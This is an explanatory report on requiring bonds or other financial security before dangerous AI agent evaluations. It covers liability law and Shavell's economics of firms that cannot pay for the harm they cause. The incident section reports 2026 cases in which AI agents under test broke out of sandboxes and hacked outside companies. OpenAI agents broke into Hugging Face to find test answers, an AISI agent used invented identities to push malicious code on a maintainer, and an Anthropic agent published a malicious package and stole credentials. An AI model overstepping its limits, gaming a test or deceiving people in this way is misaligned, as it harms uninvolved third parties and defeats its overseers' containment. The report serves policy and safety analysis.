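# Whether AI developers can be required to post a bond covering the worst-case damage of a dangerous agent evaluation

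## What is being tested and what a bond is

A dangerous agent evaluation is a test of how much harm an AI agent could do, for example by breaking into computer systems. An agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, forms a plan and acts on it with little or no human supervision. Testers usually switch off some of the agent's safeguards first, and some testers give it internet access. In 2026 several agents under test attacked companies and people who had no part in the tests. Could the law require whoever runs such a test to first post a bond large enough to cover the worst damage the test might do?

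No known law or drafted bill requires a bond for an individual AI evaluation. Members of Congress responded to the first of the 2026 disclosures with a bill on emergency shutdowns. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to act against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

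Compulsory cover is common in other industries. Owners of American nuclear plants must carry liability insurance under a 1957 law (NRC, *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*), and operators of hazardous waste sites must show that they can pay to close them. Most proposals for AI involve insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for compulsory catastrophe cover for a few major developers, and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose an insurance market for AI agents. Both proposals concern insurance for companies, whereas an evaluation bond would cover a single test. The hard part of such a bond is setting the amount, because the worst-case loss is the largest damage the evaluation could cause, however unlikely, and this has no obvious limit for software that can spread by itself.

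### What the tests measure

Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment tests. An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model would enable a particular person, or the model itself, to accomplish. Musheno considers an impressive skill dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on causing harm, such as the expertise or time an attack would otherwise take.

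Such evaluations cover biology, nuclear weapons and hacking, but a bond matters most for hacking, because a cyber evaluation gives an agent working tools and a network, so the agent can do real damage during the test. By contrast, Musheno cites a biology study in which participants produced written protocols for recovering a virus. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

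The usual format is a capture-the-flag challenge. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes it, the model receives a fictional scenario in which secret information, the flag, is stored on another machine on the network. The model must break into that machine and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find. The challenge often takes place in a cyber range, which is a simulated network.

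One evaluation consists of many runs. In a July 2026 exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). Irregular, a contractor that tests unreleased models for the large developers, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a pre-release assessment typically involves at least thousands of simulations and takes about 48 to 72 hours. A bond "per evaluation" would therefore have to cover a whole batch of runs, and the tester would often need it at a few days' notice.

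Developers ship their models with several layers of protection, including classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity, and safety training, which shapes how the model itself responds. Testers turn the classifiers off because a test with them on would measure the classifiers as much as the model. AISI says it does so "to best assess the maximum capability of models", and OpenAI (2026) gives much the same reason in its account of a July 2026 incident.

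Testers vary in how much protection they remove. In the runs behind its three incidents, Anthropic had dropped the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the safety training. It sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Anthropic says the practice is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The agent in the test is more dangerous than the product on sale, so the product's loss record is a poor guide for pricing a bond on the test.

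In a live evaluation, the tester deliberately gives the agent access to the internet or other real systems. AISI's July exercise, for example, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers rely on the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic.

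In an isolated evaluation, the tester intends to cut the agent off from real systems by running it in an environment called a sandbox. In OpenAI's July test, which was of this type, the agents could reach the network only through an internal server, and only to install software packages. Isolation can fail, however. OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw in that server's software, and OpenAI (2026), in a later post on third-party testing, reports that a misconfiguration had left one of Irregular's supposedly sealed environments open to the internet. For an isolated evaluation, an underwriter would first assess how likely containment is to fail, while for a live one they would assess what the agent can reach and what it might do there.

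Four kinds of organisation run these tests or help run them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models. Government institutes such as AISI test them as trusted partners, with permission to disable the developers' filters. Non-profits such as METR do similar work, and Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate its incidents independently. Contractors such as Irregular build the test environments and often run them. A single evaluation can also be split between organisations. In the tests Anthropic reviewed, Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, and Irregular supplied the environment, so a law requiring "the tester" to post a bond would have to specify which company that is.

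### How a surety bond works

A surety bond is a promise by one party to be liable to a second if a third fails in its duty. According to *Surety Bonds*, from the North Carolina Department of Insurance, the principal (the bonded party) owes the duty, the bond protects the obligee (the beneficiary), and the surety, an insurance company, issues the bond. Government agencies require such bonds to reduce the public's responsibility for what others do. Courts require them of litigants, partly to ensure that damages can be paid.

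In a hypothetical case, a regulator tells a developer to post a $10 million bond before a live cyber evaluation. The developer applies to a surety, which examines its finances and record. Travelers, an American insurer, describes sureties doing the same for building subcontractors. The surety agrees to issue the bond for a $100,000 fee, and the developer signs an indemnity agreement, a promise to repay whatever the surety pays out. The regulator holds the bond for the benefit of anyone the test harms. The bond's condition is that the developer pays outsiders the compensation it legally owes them.

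During the test, the agent breaks into a freight company and wipes its booking records, causing a $6 million loss. The developer is liable but does not pay, so the regulator claims on the bond. The surety checks the claim and pays out $6 million, which goes to the freight company. The surety then recovers the $6 million from the developer under the indemnity agreement, so the developer bears the full loss as well as the fee for the bond.

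If the developer goes bankrupt before repaying the surety, the surety loses whatever it cannot recover. If the damage is $25 million, the surety pays only $10 million, and the freight company must pursue the developer for the other $15 million. If the test harms nobody, the regulator releases the bond and the developer has lost only the fee it paid.

A surety bond moves fairly little risk away from the bonded party, because the surety mainly takes on the risk that the bonded party cannot repay it. Liability insurance has two parties, and the insurer keeps the loss. HUB International, an insurance broker, says that a surety expects no losses and charges a fee for extending credit, while an insurer expects losses and charges according to their likelihood. A bond should therefore be cheap for a developer with plenty of cash. A small non-profit running the same test would probably pay much more,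 if any surety would bond it at all.

### Other ways to secure the money

Financial security is any arrangement that makes money available for future damage, and regulators seldom insist on one form of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets waste-site operators use several instruments, alone or in combination. For the clean-up of contaminated land, EPA's *Financial Assurance in Superfund Settlements* lists surety bonds, insurance, bank letters of credit and money held in trust as acceptable. A company may instead offer a corporate guarantee or pass a financial test, and in some circumstances it may use an escrow account.

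Escrow is the simplest arrangement. The developer gives its own money to a neutral holder, who releases it when a stated condition is met. No one has to rely on the developer's ability to pay later, but the developer can't use the money in the meantime. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) applies escrow to commercial AI agents. A customer's fee stays in escrow until the agent's work passes a check, and for tasks that move funds, the provider also posts collateral. Unlike that scheme, which protects a paying customer, an evaluation bond would have to protect people who have no dealings with the developer.

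A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the beneficiary when the beneficiary presents the documents specified in the letter. The bank then collects from its customer, so the economics resemble those of a surety bond, but the bank does not normally investigate whether the customer defaulted. A surety bond can be slower to pay. Under the EPA's landfill rules, the surety becomes liable once the operator fails to do what the bond requires, and it pays into a standby trust fund that the operator must set up in advance.

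Corporate financial tests are the loosest accepted form, because the company shows a strong balance sheet but sets nothing aside. Meeting a bond requirement this way, with the company's own promise to pay, is called self-bonding.

A catastrophe bond is a different kind of bond, sold as an investment. Investors put up money, which a separate legal entity holds as collateral. They earn a high rate of interest in return for the risk of losing that money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for the extreme risks of AI developers in general. Investors who lose their money have no claim against the developer, and in that respect a catastrophe bond works like insurance.

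*Resourced Authority* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which the deployer of an AI agent forfeits a bond when someone verifies that the agent did harm. The bond is the most the deployer can lose if the agent stayed within its authorised limits, but the deployer's liability has no cap if the agent went outside them. The model deals with agents already in use. If it were applied to tests, an agent that broke out of its sandbox would by definition have left its limits, so the bond would not cap liability for the harm.

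### Negligence, strict liability and inability to pay

None of these instruments creates a duty to compensate anyone. In the hypothetical case, the surety paid because the developer was already liable under tort law.

Under the negligence rule, which is the dominant one, an injurer pays for harm only if it took less care than the standard the courts set (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) apply this rule to a dangerous model evaluation in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They think a company would plausibly be liable for careless containment if researchers assessing a model prompted it to write a computer worm, and the worm escaped the test environment through a containment flaw and spread to millions of machines.

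The outcome of a real case is harder to predict. Courts give weight to industry custom, and AISI describes open internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in frontier evaluations, so a tester could cite that in its defence. The injured party could answer that the practice was careless once models had become so capable.

Strict liability means the injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are reluctant to add new activities.

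An evaluation costs a careful tester more under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose, for illustration, that proper care costs $1 million per evaluation and still leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 million in damage, so the expected damage is $500,000. Under negligence, the tester pays only the $1 million, because it owes nothing for accidents that happen despite due care. Under strict liability, it must also pay for any damage, which brings its average cost to $1.5 million. Shavell shows that the negligence rule therefore leads injurers to engage in a risky activity too often, even if they are careful each time. The negligence rule also limits what a bond can do for victims, because a bond that secures legal liability pays nothing when the tester is not at fault.

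A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court could order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. In the evaluation above, a tester worth $50 million would face an expected payment of $50,000 under strict liability, a tenth of the expected damage. Trout points out that large firms can be judgment-proof too, though for them it matters only in large catastrophes. His examples of catastrophic accidents include a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

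### Three separate questions

Whether a developer can be required to post a worst-case bond depends on three separate questions. The first is whether a legislature, agency or court may legally demand security for an evaluation, and from whom. The second is how to calculate the amount. The third is whether any surety, insurer, bank or investor would provide the security.

Nuclear power shows how a requirement for financial security can succeed without covering the worst case. Congress required plant owners to carry insurance, and insurers provide it. Owners pay premiums for $500 million of private insurance against damage beyond the site, according to the NRC, and the total pool now exceeds $16 billion. The same law capped what each owner could owe, and the required sum is based on that cap. The worst imaginable accident could cost more.

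A legislature could copy the requirement for AI evaluations and still be unable to set a true worst-case figure. A surety needs a stated maximum before it can sign, and the damage from the escaped worm in van der Merwe and colleagues' example has no maximum. Even a finite figure might be too large for sureties to cover. AI Frontiers warns that the harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed the capital of any single insurer and strain the reinsurers that back the whole industry. For the most extreme losses, Trout and colleagues therefore look beyond ordinary insurance to a mutual owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and a public backstop, which is a government promise to cover losses above a set amount that is covered privately.

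## What agent evaluations have damaged so far

Anyone pricing a bond would start with past losses, and all the known losses from agent evaluations date from 2026. In an August letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models attacking real people and companies on their own. AISI has disclosed a similar case. A model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, also got onto the internet during a test but didn't attack anyone.

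### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran an isolated evaluation of two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might store the answers, and they broke into its systems to get them.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets on Hugging Face's live service. They copied four private code repositories, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's computing infrastructure, and took credentials for its cloud accounts and staff messaging platform. The customer content they accessed was limited to five datasets, all apparently connected with the exercises, according to the summary of Hugging Face's post-mortem reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents also read some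 technical records of search queries.

The agents seem to have destroyed very little. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the post-mortem, noted that the agent sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The loss was therefore small mainly because of how the agent behaved. An agent with the same access and a reason to delete things could have done far more damage, and a worst-case bond would have to cover that larger loss.

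More affected third parties came to light over the following weeks. On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Early reports suggested that Modal itself had been breached, but Hugging Face later corrected its account.

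Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, although noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes alerts that the company failed to escalate during the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

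OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal server and took it offline. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

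### The AI Security Institute

AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test across 10 of the 122 runs in its July live evaluation. Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and it sent other people messages, some with harmful files attached. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

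AISI found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had a limited real-world effect and several attempts came close to succeeding. The known burden fell on the maintainer, the people who received the messages, and GitHub, which hosted the project. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

An insurer that counted only paid losses would record a loss close to zero for this case. If the maintainer had approved the code, the damage could have spread to anyone who used the project, and AISI had no way to limit how many people that would be.

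### Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot

Anthropic's three cases happened during evaluations run with Irregular. Both companies believed the environments had no internet access. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 past runs, six of which had led to a break-in.

Four of the six runs hit the same company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target in the exercise. The agents took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of its cases.

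In another run, an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The agent collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not known of the company when it published the package. In the last case, an agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

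Neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have named these victims in advance, so a bond could not have listed its beneficiaries at the start.

Meta has disclosed much less. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company during a test with Irregular, again through unintended internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular notified the company and considers the matter closed, while Meta has not named the company or disclosed whether the breach exposed any data. An unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* says the model also changed the victim's internal systems. If so, the victim would have had to find and undo those changes. In her letter, Blunt Rochester asked Meta for a timeline showing when it detected the breach and when it told the victim.

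The Moonshot case involved no loss to outsiders. Frontier Security, a testing firm, was evaluating Moonshot's Kimi K3 when the model reached GitHub. The firm said it had not intentionally enabled internet access. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) notes that the model did not try to hack anything and that the answers to its test were freely available online. Frontier Security blamed a leak in Inspect, AISI's free testing software. AISI rejected this and said users are responsible for configuring the software, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

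### Incidents that did not come from evaluations

Two other incidents from 2026 do not belong in the count. On 11 May, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a registry for Ruby software. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) infer from the public packages that these were internal OpenAI agents performing web-lookup tasks. Nothing published so far shows that the agents were under evaluation.

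In June an OpenAI agent accessed non-public data on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Officials said the agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). A health research task is not a dangerous agent evaluation either.

A bond tied to evaluations would not cover such incidents or some of what happens during training. OpenAI reports that on 26 May agents in a separate research workload used six access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and created a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July breach.

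### How long the testers took to notice

The delays below run from the first known activity against outsiders (in OpenAI's case, the first internet access) until the tester knew its agents were responsible.

| Tester | Internet access | Outsiders affected | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not intended | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and users of other services | Hugging Face | 12 days |
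| AISI | Intended | An open-source maintainer, GitHub and some of its users | AISI | About 3 days |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Not intended | Three organisations and the owners of other systems that ran the package | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest case |
| Meta, with Irregular | Not intended | One unnamed company | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

AISI was the quickest, but the alert came from its general security monitoring because it had no system watching the evaluation itself. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and identified all three cases by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so until then they could not have claimed for them.

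### What kinds of loss the incidents caused

Most of the visible cost is investigation and repair. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the breach to law enforcement, with staff working around the clock. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which made a little work for people whose accounts the agents may never have touched. Hugging Face limited the cost by using AI tools to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days.

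Hugging Face has not published the total cost of its repairs. The only known dollar figure comes from METR (2026), which reviewed the models' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits (prepaid access to the models). This was part of the cost of studying the agents afterwards, so it is a poor guide to what Hugging Face spent on repairs.

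OpenAI also had costs. It started a full rebuild of a compromised cluster, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. Those costs may well exceed Hugging Face's, but a bond that protects outsiders would not cover them.

Evaluations have caused little known business interruption. No outside victim is known to have reported an outage or lost sales, and Hugging Face apologised for "any disruption" without describing one. The clearest outage was inside OpenAI, where heavy agent activity made the internal server unavailable on 4 July. The RubyGems case gives a better idea of what an outside business might face. Its security team paused new sign-ups and spent hours responding, according to the team's post, quoted in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026).

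Data exposure is harder to value. Anthropic gives the number of database rows but not their contents, and exposing several hundred customer records would cost a company much more than exposing several hundred lines of stock codes. At Hugging Face, the agents copied some private data into public datasets, where other people could have read it. Stolen credentials are also hard to value because they cause no loss if the owner replaces them in time, but could cause a large one if somebody else finds them first.

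Downstream harm has affected many parties, but apparently most of them only slightly. The PyPI package ran on 15 systems within an hour, and Anthropic describes serious consequences for the owner of only one. The Hugging Face attack also involved private files from CyberGym, another set of hacking exercises, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. If test solutions leaked, the exercises would become less useful to everyone who relies on them, and that loss would be difficult to prove in court or express in dollars.

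### Compensation and legal action

There is no known lawsuit, settlement or compensation payment over any of these evaluations. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for cybersecurity work and offered to help it use OpenAI's models for defence. Anthropic said it was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had reached, but did not say who would pay. As far as is publicly known, outsiders have covered their own costs.

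This could change, because more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Such a request stops a company from discarding possible evidence and often comes before a formal investigation. Axios mentions consumer-protection, privacy and computer-crime laws as possible grounds. It also reports a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT, but mentions none over a test.

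Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 program that spread across the early internet, which he describes as another experiment that escaped the lab. A prosecution would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face. The absence of civil claims is weak evidence that the losses were trivial, since a company may prefer to absorb a moderate loss rather than sue a developer it works with.

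### From known losses to the chance of a catastrophe

Evaluations run by different kinds of testers have harmed outsiders, whether or not the agents were meant to have internet access. These cases are enough to justify asking who should pay for ordinary losses. It is already hard to estimate how often such losses occur, because only Anthropic and AISI have published both the number of incidents and the number of runs.

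Anthropic found a break-in in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found out-of-scope actions in about one run in 12. AISI ran a live evaluation and counted attempts, the most serious of which failed. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions. Averaging the two rates would therefore not give an underwriter an accurate rate for either kind of test.

The contractor Irregular supplied the misconfigured environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in a separate OpenAI test, so its errors led to incidents at three developers. A surety that had bonded all three could have faced several claims at once.

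The record is much too short to rule out a substantial risk of catastrophe. None of Anthropic's 141,006 runs appears to have caused one. If that is correct and each run carried the same independent risk, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on that risk, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of runs, or about one in 47,000. An evaluation of 5,000 runs could therefore carry a risk of catastrophe as high as 10% without contradicting the data.

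The true figure is probably far lower, but no one can establish that from the loss record. To lower the upper limit to one in a million per assessment, testers would need about three million assessments without a catastrophe. Models and safeguards would also have to stay the same throughout, and neither will. AISI admits that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. Since July, testers have tightened their controls while models have continued to improve, so last summer's rate could overstate or understate the risk of the next test.

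Undisclosed incidents also make the record less accurate. Anthropic searched its old transcripts only because OpenAI had gone public, and without that search its three cases might still be unknown. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. According to the Australian news agency AAP, Reuters reported that OpenAI had widened its investigation after finding signs of other breakouts.

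The excluded incidents show how long disclosure can take. Four months passed before Kitts and colleagues publicly linked OpenAI to the RubyGems attack, and Willison says OpenAI had not told RubyGems in the meantime. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that OpenAI also took months to disclose the Medicare breach.

Missing cases make incidents look rarer than they are. They may also make the typical incident look more expensive than it is, because victims are more likely to notice severe damage than a few stolen passwords. Better disclosure would help an underwriter estimate the frequency and typical cost of incidents when setting a price, but it would still provide no example of the extreme loss that a worst-case bond is meant to cover.

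## Why ask for the money before the test

The main economic argument for demanding money in advance, like the proposals for compulsory AI insurance, builds on the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell modelled in 1986. A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little incentive to prevent it. The argument doesn't depend on the loss record, which can't show how bad an evaluation could get.

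### Why a firm with too little to lose takes too little care

In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and spending more lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets y are smaller than h can pay only y after an accident. It therefore minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little on care.

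Suppose a developer plans a live evaluation with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and victims could collect at most $50 billion from the developer. A precaution costing $1 billion would cut the probability to 0.5%. Expected damage would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the precaution would save society more than it costs. But the developer's own expected payment would fall only from $500 million to $250 million, so the developer would not spend $1 billion on the precaution.

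The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $200 billion to lose. The threshold is lower under the negligence rule, because if courts count the precaution as due care, it saves the developer the whole $500 million. A developer with $100 billion to lose would then take the precaution, but one with $50 billion still would not.

Limited assets also distort the decision to run the test at all. Even with the precaution, this evaluation costs society $3.5 billion on average, including the precaution itself. The developer, which skips the precaution, expects to pay only $500 million. It would therefore go ahead with a test worth $2 billion to it, although the cost to society is higher than that. (The comparison leaves out whatever the public gains from the test.)

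Firms in this position have little reason to insure themselves voluntarily. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets could buy full cover for a $100,000 liability, but 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In the model, a firm that is indifferent to risk never buys such cover, which is the basic case for making it compulsory.

A regulator that knew about the $1 billion precaution could order the developer to take it. Shavell counts direct safety rules among the remedies, but their value depends on how well the regulator can design them, and a firm that obeys them still doesn't pay for the damage that remains likely. Financial security makes more sense where the developer, or whoever guarantees its debts, knows better than the regulator which precautions work.

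### What a bond would change

Suppose the law makes the developer put its $50 billion in escrow before the test. Victims would get their money sooner and more reliably. But the developer would still have $50 billion to lose, and the precaution would still save it only $250 million.

Escrow adds deterrence only if the money might otherwise have disappeared. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that firms can sometimes shield assets from liability. A developer could also spend its cash on chips, or pledge its data centres to lenders who would collect before the victims did. If only $30 billion would otherwise remain by the time of a judgment, the precaution would save the developer $150 million without escrow and $250 million with it.

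A surety provides money that victims could not otherwise reach. No surety could issue a $500 billion bond, but a hypothetical one shows how the incentive works. After an accident, the surety would recover at most the developer's $50 billion and lose the other $450 billion. An accurate fee would be about $4.5 billion without the precaution and $2.25 billion with it. The precaution would therefore save the developer $2.25 billion in fees and $0.25 billion in its own expected losses, making it worth $2.5 billion to the developer, the same as its value to society.

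| Arrangement | What the $1 billion precaution saves the developer | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| No security | $250 million | No |
| $50 billion of its own money in escrow | $250 million | No |
| $500 billion surety bond, with a fee that reflects precautions | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| $500 billion surety bond, with a flat fee | About $227 million | No |
| $500 billion insurance policy, with a flat premium | Nothing | No |

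The surety would charge a flat fee if it couldn't tell whether the developer had taken the precaution. The bond then slightly weakens the incentive to take it, because paying a $4.5 billion fee leaves the developer with only $45.5 billion to lose. Shavell calls this a premium-related moral hazard. Even with a flat fee, the developer now bears the full $5 billion of expected damage, so it no longer runs a test worth only $2 billion to it.

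Full insurance does worse than a surety bond when nobody can observe the developer's precautions, because the insured developer has nothing left at stake. Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its staff or how often it inspects the plant, the utility may cut back on both. With a surety bond, the utility would still risk losing its $200 million, because the surety would seek repayment after paying a claim.

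### How much security the theory supports

Shavell's 2005 article compares two requirements. One admits only firms with a minimum level of assets, while the other lets a firm make up any shortfall with insurance. The first excludes careful firms along with careless ones. For example, a chemical plant might have expected losses of only $100,000 but a worst case of several million. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out an owner who could easily afford the $100,000.

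The best asset requirement in the model is always below the full harm. When the requirement is just under the full harm, every firm admitted has nearly enough at stake to behave well, so lowering it slightly does almost no damage and lets in some firms whose activity is worth more than it costs.

Requiring insurance lets in more of these firms, since they need only afford the premium. In one of Shavell's numerical examples, there is a 10% chance of an accident that causes a loss of 100, however much care people take. The best asset requirement is 50, but an insurance requirement of 100 discourages the same harmful activity and admits anyone who can pay the premium of 10. The best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but either may be better when they can't.

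The model describes individuals, but Shavell adds that firms can often borrow against future profits to pay a premium, so requiring full cover is less likely to exclude a worthwhile business. Full cover is therefore desirable for firms if insurers can observe their care, but not necessarily otherwise. A non-profit tester such as METR has no profits to borrow against, so it is more like the individuals in the model. Shavell also says the argument is strongest when the victims are not the firm's customers, because customers can refuse to buy from a dangerous firm, whereas the outsiders harmed in the 2026 evaluations had no such choice.

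A bond can be smaller than the worst-case loss and still make the developer take precautions. In the invented case, having $200 billion at stake is enough, although the possible damage is $500 billion. A larger bond could also compensate victims better, but Shavell considers this a weak reason to require one. According to a 2002 survey he cites, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid through the American tort system, and lawyers took much of the rest.

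### Depositing the worst believable loss

A proposal from environmental economics starts from the worst case. *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) deals with activities that have no precedent, so nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. The idea grew out of refundable deposits. In a 1971 version, Robert Solow suggested charging users of a material the cost to society of disposing of it in the most harmful way possible.

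Perrings bases the bond on the expected damage from the familiar parts of an activity and the "focus loss" from the unprecedented parts. The focus loss is roughly the worst outcome the authority finds believable, and it counts in full however unlikely it may be. The term comes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who described decisions by how much an outcome would surprise people instead of by its probability. Perrings suggests that the Chernobyl accident made a meltdown at similar plants much easier to believe in, though it may not have changed the probability of one. The break-in at Hugging Face may have made escapes from a test environment easier to believe in too. Under this scheme, it could have raised the bond for the next test even though the damage was modest.

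The authority revises the bond as knowledge improves, which gives the developer a reason to pay for research. Suppose the bond equals the expected damage from an evaluation's familiar risks, $20 million, plus the worst believable loss, $10 billion. If financing the bond costs 5% a year, the developer pays about $500 million a year. A study that convinced the authority to halve the worst believable loss would save the developer $250 million a year. A profit-seeking developer keeps funding research until another dollar of it saves only a dollar in bond costs. If the bond is so expensive that the activity would lose money, the developer either waits and continues its research or gives up.

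This scheme doesn't suit evaluations well because they are short. Financing the same bond for a three-day test would cost only about $4 million, so the study would save about $2 million and might not be worth doing. The incentive to do the study would be much stronger if the authority held the bond for the months it can take to discover a break-in, or if the developer ran one test after another.

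*A flexible assurance bonding system* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes returning a firm's bond, with part of the interest, only if the firm proves that the suspected damage has not occurred and will not occur. If damage does occur, the bond pays for repairs and compensates the injured. The public no longer has to prove that the activity is dangerous.

Much of the evidence about what an AI agent could do comes from dangerous evaluations, the same activity that would require the bond. A developer could first gather evidence more safely, for instance by hiring human hackers to attack the sandbox or by testing a weaker model. Good results might justify a smaller bond for the next test, but they could hardly prove that a much more capable agent would do no damage.

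Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, noted that economists had worked out the benefits of environmental bonds but had made little systematic effort to explore their limits. They turned to labour economics, where researchers had asked why employers don't make workers post a bond against slacking. Two standard answers are that workers lack the cash and that an employer could keep the money by falsely accusing a good worker.

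Both problems would arise with evaluations. A $10 billion deposit would stop even a careful tester if it was small. The authority holding the deposit might also be slow to return it, especially under Perrings's plan, in which the interest funds public research and a larger bond earns more interest. The firm is biased toward a smaller bond, and Perrings expects research funded by the firm to play down the danger. He allows for an arbitrating body to set the bond's value, which would limit both biases. A surety could reduce the cash a tester needs, but it would probably want collateral from a financially weak one.

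The evidence from bonds in use is fairly encouraging. Boyd, who reviewed American bonding rules for polluters, finds that they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery, although their design could be better. Trout cites studies of environmental liability which found that firms behave worse when they can't pay for the harm they cause, and that compulsory insurance can help. But most such rules cover familiar losses, such as the cost of cleaning up an abandoned site, so the evidence supports compulsory security for those losses better than it supports a deposit against the worst damage anyone finds credible.

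### Weil's proposals for AI developers

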